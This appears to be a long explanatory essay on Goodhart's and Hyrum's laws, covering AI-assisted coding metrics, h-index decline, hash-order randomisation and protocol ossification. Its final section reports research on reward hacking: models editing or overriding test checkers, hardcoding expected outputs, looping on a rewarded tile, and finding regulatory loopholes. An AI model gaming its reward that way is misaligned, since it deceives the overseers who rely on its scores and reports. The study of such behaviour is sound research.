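The timing check is the weakest of these. AI makes padding much easier, so a developer who wanted to pad might start as soon as they got the tool. Developers who never used AI faced the same target, but padding would have taken them more effort. The size check is better evidence, at least against splitting. It can't rule out long-winded code, because lines per pull request rose while the number of files hardly changed. He and colleagues acknowledge this and say that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplished.

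They did find a bottleneck in review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Most reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pull requests since AI began writing them, and they regarded low-effort ones from newcomers as a problem.

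By 2026, a person was therefore less likely to have looked at the code in a merged pull request, so the count of merged pull requests meant something different even if no developer had padded it. There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, and after merging an AI-written pull request they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these coarse signals would miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

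On balance, this looks like a real increase in the amount of code, with a bottleneck in review and no clear sign of gaming.

### From lines of code to downloads

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the effects of AI coding tools through to software releases. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their activity changed. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the programmer. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version that the developer publishes.

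| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With all the tools combined, including autonomous agents, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The number of new apps in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores also grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

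Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern in this table as a bottleneck. A bakery that buys a mixer eight times faster but keeps the same oven will not bake much more bread. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the best fit to the autocomplete figures implies that neither is a good substitute for the other. They did not study a target, so the table is not evidence of Goodhart's law.

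Other explanations could account for part of the gap. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the number of lines, though this would not explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Some developers may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy. The same method found that adopting Docker, a tool without AI, was associated with 23% more commits in the long run. The new apps in the app stores may be worse, or users may be slow to find them, and Demirer and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between the two. Eastwood is more confident, calling human bottlenecks "the culprit" in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary for MIT Sloan.

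If a developer's lines of code and releases both changed by the average for interactive agents, the developer would write about seven times as many lines per release as before, even though nobody had set a target. If a manager had introduced a target for lines of code in the same month, the increase in lines per release would have looked like a textbook Goodhart effect.

### What a proper test needs

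Detecting a Goodhart effect requires measuring the goal independently of the proxy and comparing the correlation between them before and after the proxy becomes a target. It also requires a similar group that has no such target, since the correlation might have changed anyway.

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) did much of this for scientists. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if they have 20 papers with at least 20 citations each, but not 21 papers with at least 21. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and it now influences hiring, promotion and funding. Koltun and Hafner took 1,000 of the most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics). For each year, they compared the researchers' ranking by h-index with their ranking by scientific awards, such as Nobel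 Prizes and memberships of national academies.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of scientists in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average over all four fields and two citation databases was 0.27 in 1989 and 0.16 in 2019.

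The timing fits Goodhart's law, but the cause may instead be the growth of author lists over the same years. Among the highly cited physicists, the average paper had 121 coauthors in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Large research consortia list all their members on every paper, and each member gets full credit for the citations. Consortia may well do this for reasons unrelated to the h-index. When Koltun and Hafner removed scientists who averaged more than 100 coauthors, the correlation still declined, so the largest teams are not the whole explanation. Other traditional citation measures also became less informative, which suggests a general change in how scientists publish. But efforts to raise the h-index could have affected those measures too, because scientists who join more papers to raise their h-index also raise their total citations.

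Awards are also only a proxy for reputation, and about three-quarters of the 4,000 scientists had none. The study covers only people who ended up highly cited. Citations are so closely tied to the h-index that selecting on them can by itself weaken the correlation, as selection did among the head teacher's top 1%. The study also has no comparison group, such as scientists in a country where nobody used the h-index for hiring.

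The nearest substitute is h-frac, a version of the h-index that divides each paper's citations by its number of authors. Institutions had not adopted it on any scale, and its average τ went from 0.28 in 1989 to 0.32 in 2019. H-frac stayed informative while the targeted measure declined, as Goodhart's law predicts. But h-frac also corrects for long author lists, and that correction would explain the difference without Goodhart's law.

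A weaker correlation does not necessarily mean a worse result, so a software company would also have to check whether the goal itself had improved. It could exempt some teams from the target and ask customers to rate a random sample of finished work before announcing the target and again a year later. He and colleagues could not run such a test because the company they studied gave everyone the same target and their data did not include its release records.

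### Remedies

Keeping a metric out of pay and promotion decisions should remove much of the reason to game it, but only if employees believe it is kept out. Amazon told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several told the *Financial Times* they worried that managers were watching anyway. Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that in October the company revised its guideline for software engineers, which treats AI metrics as flawed but still counts them.

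Meta went further. It had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In September it told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). Meta describes this as a clarification and says it has always judged people by their contributions. It is too early to tell whether either company's change has stopped the padding.

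A company can also audit the work behind a number. The four checks by He and colleagues were a kind of audit, and mostly used data that the company already had. But they ran the checks afterwards, so their results don't show whether people behave better when they expect an audit.

He and colleagues recommend pairing an output target with targets for how many changes humans review and how thoroughly. These added targets would have revealed the decline in review, which the count of merged pull requests did not measure. They did not test this approach, and reviewers could meet a coverage target by approving changes without reading them. At this company, about half of all pull requests already received a human approval without a comment. A pair of metrics is most useful when gaming one makes the other worse. For example, splitting changes raises the number of pull requests but lowers their average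 size. Lines of code and pull requests would be a poor pair because an AI agent can easily raise both.

Changing the formula may also help. Under the ordinary h-index, scientists can add a colleague's name to a paper without losing any credit, but under h-frac they each give up a share. This removes one easy trick, though h-frac's good record comes from a period when few people had a reason to look for other tricks.

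Of the metrics discussed here, the count of merged pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied comes closest to one that stayed informative after it became a target. One possible reason is that the target applied to the whole organisation, so each engineer may have had little to gain from padding their own count. The evidence that the count stayed informative covers only the amount of code that engineers merged, because nobody measured what that code was worth to customers.

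## Why do users depend on behaviour that was never promised?

An engineer who pads a count of pull requests knows what they are doing. People who rely on unpromised behaviour usually don't.

Suppose an online shop gets delivery prices from a courier's API. The courier promises a list of prices but nothing about their order. The shop's programmer tries the API a few times, sees that the cheapest price always comes first, and writes code that takes the first price in the list. Nothing in the code states this assumption, so a colleague who reads it later is unlikely to question it. Tests don't reveal it either, because a test that checks whether a certain parcel costs £4 will pass as long as the cheapest price comes first, whether or not the courier promised that order. Two years later the courier starts listing its fastest service first. The shop now buys express delivery for every parcel,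 and because no error message appears, nobody notices until they see the bill.

Relying on luck looked the same as relying on a promise until the courier changed the order. In *What Is Software Engineering?*, the opening chapter of the Google book he edited with Wright, Winters contrasts code that "happens to work" with code that "is maintainable", and says there is no perfect way to tell them apart. He adds that the difference hardly matters for a program that will run for an hour, but does matter for one that people will maintain for ten years, because most of what it depends on will probably have changed by then.

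A stable provider makes the problem worse. Each month that the order stays the same gives the shop more reason to trust it and more time to build on it. If the courier had listed its prices in a different order every day, the programmer would have noticed within the week and sorted the list.

### How many users does it take?

If each user independently relies on a quirk with probability *p* = 0.0001, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 users relies on it, and over 99% for 50,000 users.

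Providers rarely change only one behaviour at a time, though. Suppose a release alters 20 unrelated quirks, each with *p* = 0.0001. A provider with 1,000 users then has an 86% chance of breaking something for at least one user, compared with 10% for a single quirk. Hyrum's law can therefore apply at smaller numbers of users than the formula for one quirk suggests.

The assumption of independence is less realistic. Programmers copy examples from the same tutorials and build on the same libraries. Suppose the 10,000 users consist of 100 groups of 100, and everybody in a group has copied the same code, so either the whole group relies on the quirk or nobody in it does. The chance that anybody relies on it falls from 63% to 1%, but if anybody does, changing the quirk breaks the code of at least 100 users at once. The average number of users affected is one in both cases. Copying makes breakages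 rarer but larger, so a long run of harmless changes is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

The formula also uses the same *p* for every behaviour. Suppose instead that half of a system's quirks have *p* = 0.0002 and the other half have *p* = 0, because nobody could have any use for them. The average is still 0.0001, but with 10,000 users, only about 43% of the quirks will have someone relying on them, and that share can never exceed 50%, however many users there are. Wright's "all" holds only if every observable behaviour has some chance of being useful to someone. Winters comes close to admitting this when he writes that the difficulty of a change also depends on how useful people find the behaviour.

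### The order of a hash table

The standard example of Hyrum's law is the order in which a program lists the contents of a hash table. A hash table lets a program find an item quickly by its key, such as a customer's name. The program converts the key into a number, called the hash, and uses it to choose one of the table's slots.

Suppose the keys *apple*, *banana* and *carrot* have the hashes 13, 18 and 7, and each key's slot is the remainder after dividing its hash by the number of slots. In a table with eight slots, the keys go into slots 5, 2 and 7, so a program that reads the slots in turn will list banana, apple, carrot. If the table grows to 16 slots, the keys go into slots 13, 2 and 7, and the order becomes banana, carrot, apple. Both orders are by-products of the hash function and the size of the table, which engineers may want to change to make the table faster.

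The makers of Java warn in their documentation that HashMap, the language's usual hash table, "makes no guarantees as to the order of the map". In practice the order stays the same for years and changes only with some major versions of Java. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021) describes the result for a large company that keeps all its code in one repository and has to upgrade it together. Thousands of places in the code may depend on the old order, nearly always by accident. Some tests compared a result with a list in a fixed order, though the code they tested had promised no order. Others depended on the order in which the tests ran, which JUnit, a popular tool for running Java tests, did not specify. A programmer could put setup code in one test, and the others would work as long as that test happened to run first.

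The company's Java team could have reported all the faulty code to its owners and waited for them to fix it. That would have been fair, but new dependencies would have appeared before the next upgrade, and the team would have had to start again.

JUnit's maintainers faced the same problem when the order in which tests ran changed between Java 6 and Java 7. They responded by guaranteeing a test order that matched the old, accidental one.

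Kurt Kluever and Martin Buchholz instead modified the company's copy of Java to randomise the order each time a program runs. Teams still had to repair the tests that this broke, but only once. A test that expects three items in one order now passes about one time in six, and the chance of it passing ten times in a row is about one in 60 million. Its author will probably find the mistake the same day, before anybody builds on it. To investigate a failure, a programmer can set the seed, the number that determines the order, and repeat the run exactly.

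Python and Go had already made randomisation the default in 2012. Winters gives a second reason to randomise, which is to defend against an attack called hash flooding. An attacker who knows the hash function can send a website many keys that all land in the same slot. In a simple table, the program compares each new key with all the earlier ones, so 100,000 such keys would require about five billion comparisons. A secret random seed makes such keys much harder to find, so designers had a good reason to randomise even if no user had ever relied on the order.

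Python's developers later did the opposite for dictionaries, the language's main kind of hash table. In version 3.6 they redesigned dictionaries to save memory, and the new design happened to keep items in the order they were added. The developers made this order a guarantee in version 3.7, released in 2018. This took little work because the design already kept the order, though it rules out any future design that would be faster but scramble the items. They still don't guarantee an order for sets, which also use hashing.

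*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* recommends randomising hash order by default, and promising an order if the provider gains nothing from being free to change it. But users can come to depend on the randomness too. Winters mentions code that uses a hash table's random order as a slow random-number generator, and that code would break if somebody made the order predictable again.

### A warning that did not work

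Google's C++ engineers had similar trouble with a hash function. Kennelly (2025) recalls in *Performance Tip of the Week #93* that they introduced GoodFastHash as a faster alternative to the standard function and noted in a comment that they intended to change its algorithm from time to time. Tests still came to depend on the order the function produced, and some working products used its output as permanent labels for stored results. If the engineers had changed the function, those products would have looked for old results under new labels and found nothing. These dependencies delayed improvements to GoodFastHash's speed and quality.

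The engineers added randomness to a later function, absl::Hash, from the beginning. It takes almost no extra computation because it comes from the memory address of a variable, which can differ between runs. Kennelly reports that they have since been able to replace the whole implementation without fragile code blocking the change.

This is unusually good evidence for a software anecdote, because the two functions did similar jobs at the same company. GoodFastHash had only a written warning, which failed, while absl::Hash had a technical barrier, which worked. But this is still one engineer's account of two functions, and the engineers who built absl::Hash had already learnt from GoodFastHash.

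The barrier creates extra work for programs. SwissMap, a hash table that Google's engineers designed to work with such functions, takes some of its randomness from its position in memory, so two tables in the same program list their items in different orders. To copy a table, a program must therefore recalculate where every item goes instead of copying the memory as a block. Kennelly considers the extra work small compared with the benefit, but advises engineers to hide only details they are likely to change.

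### Protocols that nobody changed

Users can also come to rely on a behaviour staying the same even when its designers have announced that it will change. The designers of a protocol, a set of rules for messages between computers, usually include extension points where later engineers can add new values or features. In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Pauly (2021) collected cases in which extension points had stopped working before anybody needed them.

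One example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A client was supposed to announce the newest version it supported, and the server was supposed to choose the newest version that both knew. But servers rarely received an unfamiliar version number, so bugs in the code for handling one went unnoticed. When clients announced a new version, so many connections failed that the designers of TLS 1.3 replaced the mechanism. A different TLS field was meant to hold several types of server name, but the designers standardised only domain names. Programs now handle the field so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding other types.

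The amount of damage depended on what happened when an extension failed. Multipath TCP lets one connection use several routes through the internet. If a device along the way blocks the extension, the connection continues as ordinary TCP. TCP Fast Open, which starts sending data earlier, has to work almost everywhere. Very few network paths rejected it, but according to Thomson and Pauly those few were enough to prevent its deployment. The formula for the chance that something breaks for somebody leaves out this difference.

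These cases fit Hyrum's law only partly. A server that crashes on a new version number has a bug, and its owner gains nothing from the old number. Thomson and Pauly attribute many of the problems to mistakes and neglect. The Internet Protocol's version field is a closer fit. Some network equipment relied on every packet having the version 4 layout, whatever its version number, though the protocol's designers had never promised this. Engineers therefore had to give version 6 a separate label at a lower level of the network.

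The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, is a counterexample. It required devices to discard any message with an unfamiliar version number, and older devices did so when later versions arrived. Thomson and Pauly think this probably worked because the rule was clear and simple. So devices can still follow a written rule that has gone unused for years, at least if following it takes very little work.

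Thomson and Pauly recommend regular use for most extension points. Email programs constantly receive unfamiliar header fields, so a program that cannot ignore them fails quickly and somebody repairs it. Where real extensions are too rare, engineers can send fake ones, a practice called greasing. A client regularly offers a value that the designers have reserved and will never give a meaning. A correct server ignores the value, and a faulty one fails while it is still easy to fix. Greasing has revealed faults in TLS servers, but Thomson and Pauly say its effectiveness elsewhere is unproven. This kind of greasing also could not have protected the old TLS version mechanism.

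Operators can repair a neglected extension point later, but it is difficult. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, had an extension mechanism that some servers handled badly, so other operators installed a workaround. In 2019 they removed the workaround on an agreed "flag day". This restored the mechanism but took an enormous effort to coordinate, and a small number of servers, along with the names they served, became inaccessible to most users.

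### How much of a library do people use?

All these cases are memorable because something broke or nearly broke. Engineers seldom write about a quirk that disappeared unnoticed. Studies of software libraries (collections of ready-made functions) are less vulnerable to this bias because they count which functions people use, whether or not anything went wrong.

Zaki and Cadar (2025), in *Understanding API Usage and Testing*, searched 3,061 client programs for calls to the functions of 21 popular C libraries. Sixteen of the libraries had at least one function that no client called. In HDF5, which stores scientific data, 61% of 983 functions had no users, compared with 5% of 5,282 in the encryption library OpenSSL and none of 269 in the database SQLite. Across all 21 libraries, roughly 28% (possibly 30%) of about 20,000 functions had no users. The total is uncertain because the paper's count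 and percentage for one library, GSL, disagree. The unused functions were mostly helpers, duplicates of more popular functions, or parts of neglected modules. One such module is the "guru" interface of the mathematical library FFTW3, whose manual warns users that they could cause themselves problems by using it.

Zaki and Cadar found the calls by searching text, which is fast but makes some mistakes. Raj and Costa (2025), in *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics*, analysed the structure of the code instead. They took ten popular Java libraries and, for each, 50 established projects that used a recent version. On average, a library had 4,027 public methods (Java's kind of function), and its 50 projects together used 16% of them. Of the methods used, an average of 55% were used by only one project and 7% by ten or more.

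The number of methods with a single user gives some idea of how many more a larger sample would find in use. In AssertJ, a library for writing tests, 1,717 of the 2,210 used methods had only one user among the 50 projects, an average of 34 per project. One more project of the same kind would probably add about 34 more. In Awaitility, a smaller library, only 15 used methods had a single user, or 0.3 per project. The 16% figure is therefore specific to 50 users, and would rise with more users, quickly for some libraries and hardly at all for others.

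It may not approach 100% even in much larger samples. Zaki and Cadar cite a study by Qiu and colleagues in which 41.2% of Java 8's core methods were not used by any of 5,000 open-source Java projects.

The number of projects that declare a library as a dependency can overstate how many use it. Harrand and colleagues studied libraries from Maven, a widely used system for sharing Java code. According to Raj and Costa's summary, 41.12% of declared dependencies were unused in the compiled code. If the same share of a library's 10,000 supposed users never call it, only 5,888 do, and the chance that at least one relies on a given quirk with *p* = 0.0001 falls from 63% to about 45%.

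### Functions and behaviours

If nobody calls a function, nobody relies on how it behaves, so Hyrum's law, read literally, is false for these libraries at the sample sizes studied. The samples contain only public projects, and private ones may call the functions that the sampled projects don't. But the law's "sufficient number of users" would then have to be more than thousands of projects.

The studies are much less informative about the functions that people do call. A function that returns a list of names also has an order, a speed and an error message for bad input, and a usage count doesn't show how many of these matter to anyone. *Lightweight Syntactic API Usage Analysis with UCov* (Monce, Couturou and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier studies for recording whether a program uses a component, but not how. One client may use a component as it is, while another builds its own modified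 version on top, which the component's author never intended. The paper's tool distinguishes the two, but only through differences visible in the code, so it would not show that a client needs answers within a tenth of a second.

A single function can have plenty of hidden behaviour. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in the Java library commons-text that splits a text into words and returns them as a list. At first the list was a fresh copy, so callers could add or remove words. In version 1.10 a maintainer simplified the code, and the method began to return a list of fixed size. The method's name, its inputs and the contents of the list stayed the same, so a test that checked for "apple" and "banana" would still pass, but a program that tried to add "carrot" would fail. A usage study would miss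 this change, because it would record only that the same method was used before and after.

A direct test of Hyrum's law would change unpromised behaviours and count how many clients break. Studies of library upgrades come closest. Monce and colleagues report that when Jayasuriya and colleagues upgraded the libraries behind 8,086 Java packages, tests failed in 2.3% of cases. Gyori and colleagues found test failures for 26.9% of the libraries they could upgrade. The figures may differ because the studies counted differently. Both include changes to promised as well as unpromised behaviour, and both are probably too low because tests miss many faults. When Hejderup and Gousios planted faults in the libraries of 262 Java projects, the projects' own tests detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones.

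On this evidence, a popular function very likely has users who rely on its quirks, and their number grows with its popularity. But many functions, and presumably many behaviours, have no users at all, and most upgrades don't visibly break most clients. A provider who treated every quirk as something a user relies on would give up many improvements for no benefit.

### Is it the user's own fault?

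One objection is that users who ignore the contract deserve what they get, and *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* concedes that they are "doing it wrong". The documentation of HashMap was clear, and the online shop could have sorted its prices with one line of code. Preserving every accidental behaviour for careless users also denies a faster product to those who followed the contract.

The post replies that even the best engineers make mistakes, and blaming them does not prevent the next one. Most of the dependencies it describes were accidental, so the engineers who introduced them didn't know a rule applied there. Within one company, fault hardly matters, because the company pays for the broken program whoever wrote it.

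The reply is weaker when provider and user are separate companies. The courier can leave the repair to the shop, and will lose the shop's business only if switching couriers is worth the trouble. Documentation matters more here because it helps to settle who should pay. Winters also writes that a clear contract gives a provider some freedom to change. Wright's claim that it "does not matter what you promise" is therefore too strong, although the GoodFastHash comment shows that a warning alone may achieve little.

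### What providers can do

The table compares five defences.

| Defence | Main cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the behaviour | Slower operations, and repairs to existing code | Behaviours that nobody can usefully vary, and users who need the randomness |
| Exercise extension points | Some failures while faulty software is still in use | Parts of the mechanism that the exercise does not reach |
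| Promise the behaviour | The provider can no longer improve it freely | Every behaviour outside the promise |
| Test clients before release | Computing time and access to clients' tests | Anything the tests do not check, and clients the provider cannot see |
| Migrate clients oneself | Engineers' time at every change | Clients whose code the provider cannot edit |

Randomising is easiest before a system has any users, because no one's code needs repairing yet. It works well for details such as order, where every variant is equally good, but poorly for speed, because slowing some answers at random would make the product worse. For some details, strict testing can replace randomness. When a program adds an item to a SwissMap, the table sometimes has to move its contents, which makes any saved record of an item's location useless. In special test versions, Google's engineers treat these records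 as useless after any addition that *could* have moved the contents, even if it didn't, so that programmers can't come to rely on the contents staying in place.

Testing clients before a release requires no change to the product, but passing tests are weak evidence that the release is safe when tests catch fewer than half of planted faults. Monce and colleagues tried to detect more faults with the same tests by using a tool called Gilesi. It records the calls a client makes to a library during its tests, along with the results, and compares the recordings before and after an upgrade. In a trial with two libraries and 27 clients, they planted 158 faults by replacing the whole body of a method with a default answer. Comparing the recordings revealed 96% of the faults, while the clients' own tests revealed 89%. These faults were drastic, and all were in methods that the tests already reached,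 so the trial provides little evidence about subtler changes. The tool also flags harmless differences, which people then have to review.

Migration is the most thorough option. When Google's engineers introduced SwissMap, they could not randomise all existing tables at once, because tests and working products depended on the old order. Kennelly describes how they instead converted individual tables wherever the tests passed or the engineers could make them pass. For some older table types, they kept a list of the places still allowed to use them. Such a list could have a thousand entries, but automatic checks discouraged new uses, so it could shrink over time.

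This works for Google's internal libraries because Google can read and edit both the libraries and the code that uses them. A company that sells access to an API usually cannot see its customers' programs, let alone repair them. It can give customers notice and keep the old version running alongside the new one while they adapt, but it then has to pay for both.

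## Does Goodhart's law hold when a model is trained on a reward?

Researchers can test Goodhart's law much more cleanly in AI training than in a workplace, because they can repeat a training run with a different proxy and measure the goal separately along the way. A company that gives its engineers a target cannot rerun the same year without one.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is the proxy, and training pushes it up over thousands of rounds.

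For chatbots the grader is usually a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same question. For programming tasks the grader is usually a set of automatic tests that the model's code must pass. The model may be able to exploit loopholes in the tests, by editing them or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

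### A large model in place of human judges

The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judgement. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. The small models' scores were the proxies, and the gold model's score was the goal.

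They optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as the head teacher picked the child with the top mark. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the average gold score *R* follows these formulas:

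- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Gold scores are scaled so that the starting model's average is 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores. α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it bends down later. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and think the second formula probably fails very close to the starting model.

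For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the gold score is easy to calculate. The table uses α = 1 and two values of β, chosen for illustration, not estimated from the experiment.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
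| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 and comes at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Most of the gain comes from the first hundred answers, and the score falls only slightly even far past the peak. With β = 0.4, the peak is half as high and comes at about 12 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers then gives much worse results than taking the first one. So β determines whether the Goodhart effect is trivial or severe over this range.

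With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). For α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gold score of 1.36. If β is 0.4, the divergence at the peak rises to 20 and the score to 1.79. A developer who is slightly wrong about β could therefore stop training much too early or much too late.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it held. This is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the data. β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. More training data generally helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

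They attribute the downturn mostly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

One riddle from the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. This is higher than the sponge's gold score, so the gold model is evidently a proxy too. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation, since their set-up leaves out any difference between the gold labels and what people want.

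They also warn that their formulas may break down for models that can actively manipulate the proxy. They considered their own models too weak to do this, so they expected no adversarial Goodhart effect in their data. Models have become far more capable since 2022.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. The gain grows roughly like √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their measurements.

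The limit on *K* should therefore grow with log *M*. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. But raising the limit takes much more data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log *M* from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the achievable gain by only about 25%. The formula levels off instead of falling because it describes the best result that the data allows, and a developer who keeps optimising a flawed proxy can do worse.

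### When the grader is a program

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a replication by a software engineer, recounts that METR found unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment instead of doing the work. The most hackable task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further, usually on examples. But METR studied a finished model, and outsiders can't retrain o3 with a better reward to see whether the hacking disappears.

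In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to reward hack in the company's production coding environments. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites it among several studies in which reinforcement learning can find a rare hack and quickly make it common.

Experiments on smaller, open models compare hacking before and after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three of Alibaba's Qwen models in an environment where they could override the program that checked their answers. It then tested them on HumanEval, a different set of coding problems. Hacking increased in all three. In Qwen3-8B, the rate on HumanEval rose from 3% after fine-tuning on examples to 17% after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, the models hacked in a different way, by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into their code, so they had not simply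 memorised one trick.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that reward hacking emerged during training in all four models it tested, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. But the researchers had described the exploits to all four beforehand, either in their instructions or in made-up documents added to their training.

A model might hack only the problems it could not have solved anyway, so a higher rate of hacking does not by itself prove that the model has got worse at the intended task. Deng and colleagues classified every attempt as correct, hacking or other. Once half of the attempts are hacks, at most half can be correct, so a model that previously solved more than half has got worse. They also found that delaying the hacking improved performance on the intended task, which suggests that hacking had been displacing useful learning.

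### A boat that goes nowhere

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) measured the goal directly in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They turned a set of small puzzles from 2017 into text for language models. Some of the puzzles have two scores, a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the model should steer around a circuit. It earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn this by moving on and off a single tile.

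Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Before training, all the models scored near the minimum on every training puzzle, and the gap between visible reward and hidden score had not yet appeared. After training, all of them moved back and forth on one tile. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models immediately found a rewarding trick and never tried a full lap. But the reward also seems to be part of the cause. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the puzzle, and had a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The visible reward is therefore almost the same for going round the circuit as for going nowhere, so it would have done little to reinforce laps even if a model had tried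 one.

The result is less bleak in Absent Supervisor, a puzzle with a short cut that the designers want the model to avoid. The visible reward penalises the short cut only while a supervisor is present. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a hidden score of about 10 and a visible reward of about 25. The largest model reached about 25 and 40, although its training stopped before the scores had settled. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise that training opened a gap between the two scores. But the hidden score also rose from near its minimum. Optimising the proxy therefore helped the goal, though by less than the visible reward indicated, so these models did not show a strong Goodhart effect.

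The models were also not told what the goal was, which seems to explain a large part of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's low hidden score in Boat Race. When Çağatan and Zhao asked it to complete laps, that score rose from −9 to 22 without any training. They point out that this is still far below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told the goal, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

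### Loopholes in rules for people

Laws and contracts resemble reward functions because they set measurable conditions and leave part of their purpose unstated. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether training on a reward leads a model to find loopholes in such rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two came from real regulations with the later corrections removed, 20 contained planted loopholes, and 20 moved the planted loopholes to invented worlds.

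Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write a plan for someone acting under the rules, without instructing it to look for loopholes. A second model worked out which actions the plan involved and scored the simulated outcome. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

In the historical systems, the model rediscovered loopholes behind 61.25% of the real corrections, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a real correction. Four other open models trained the same way rediscovered loopholes behind 46% to 52% of the corrections.

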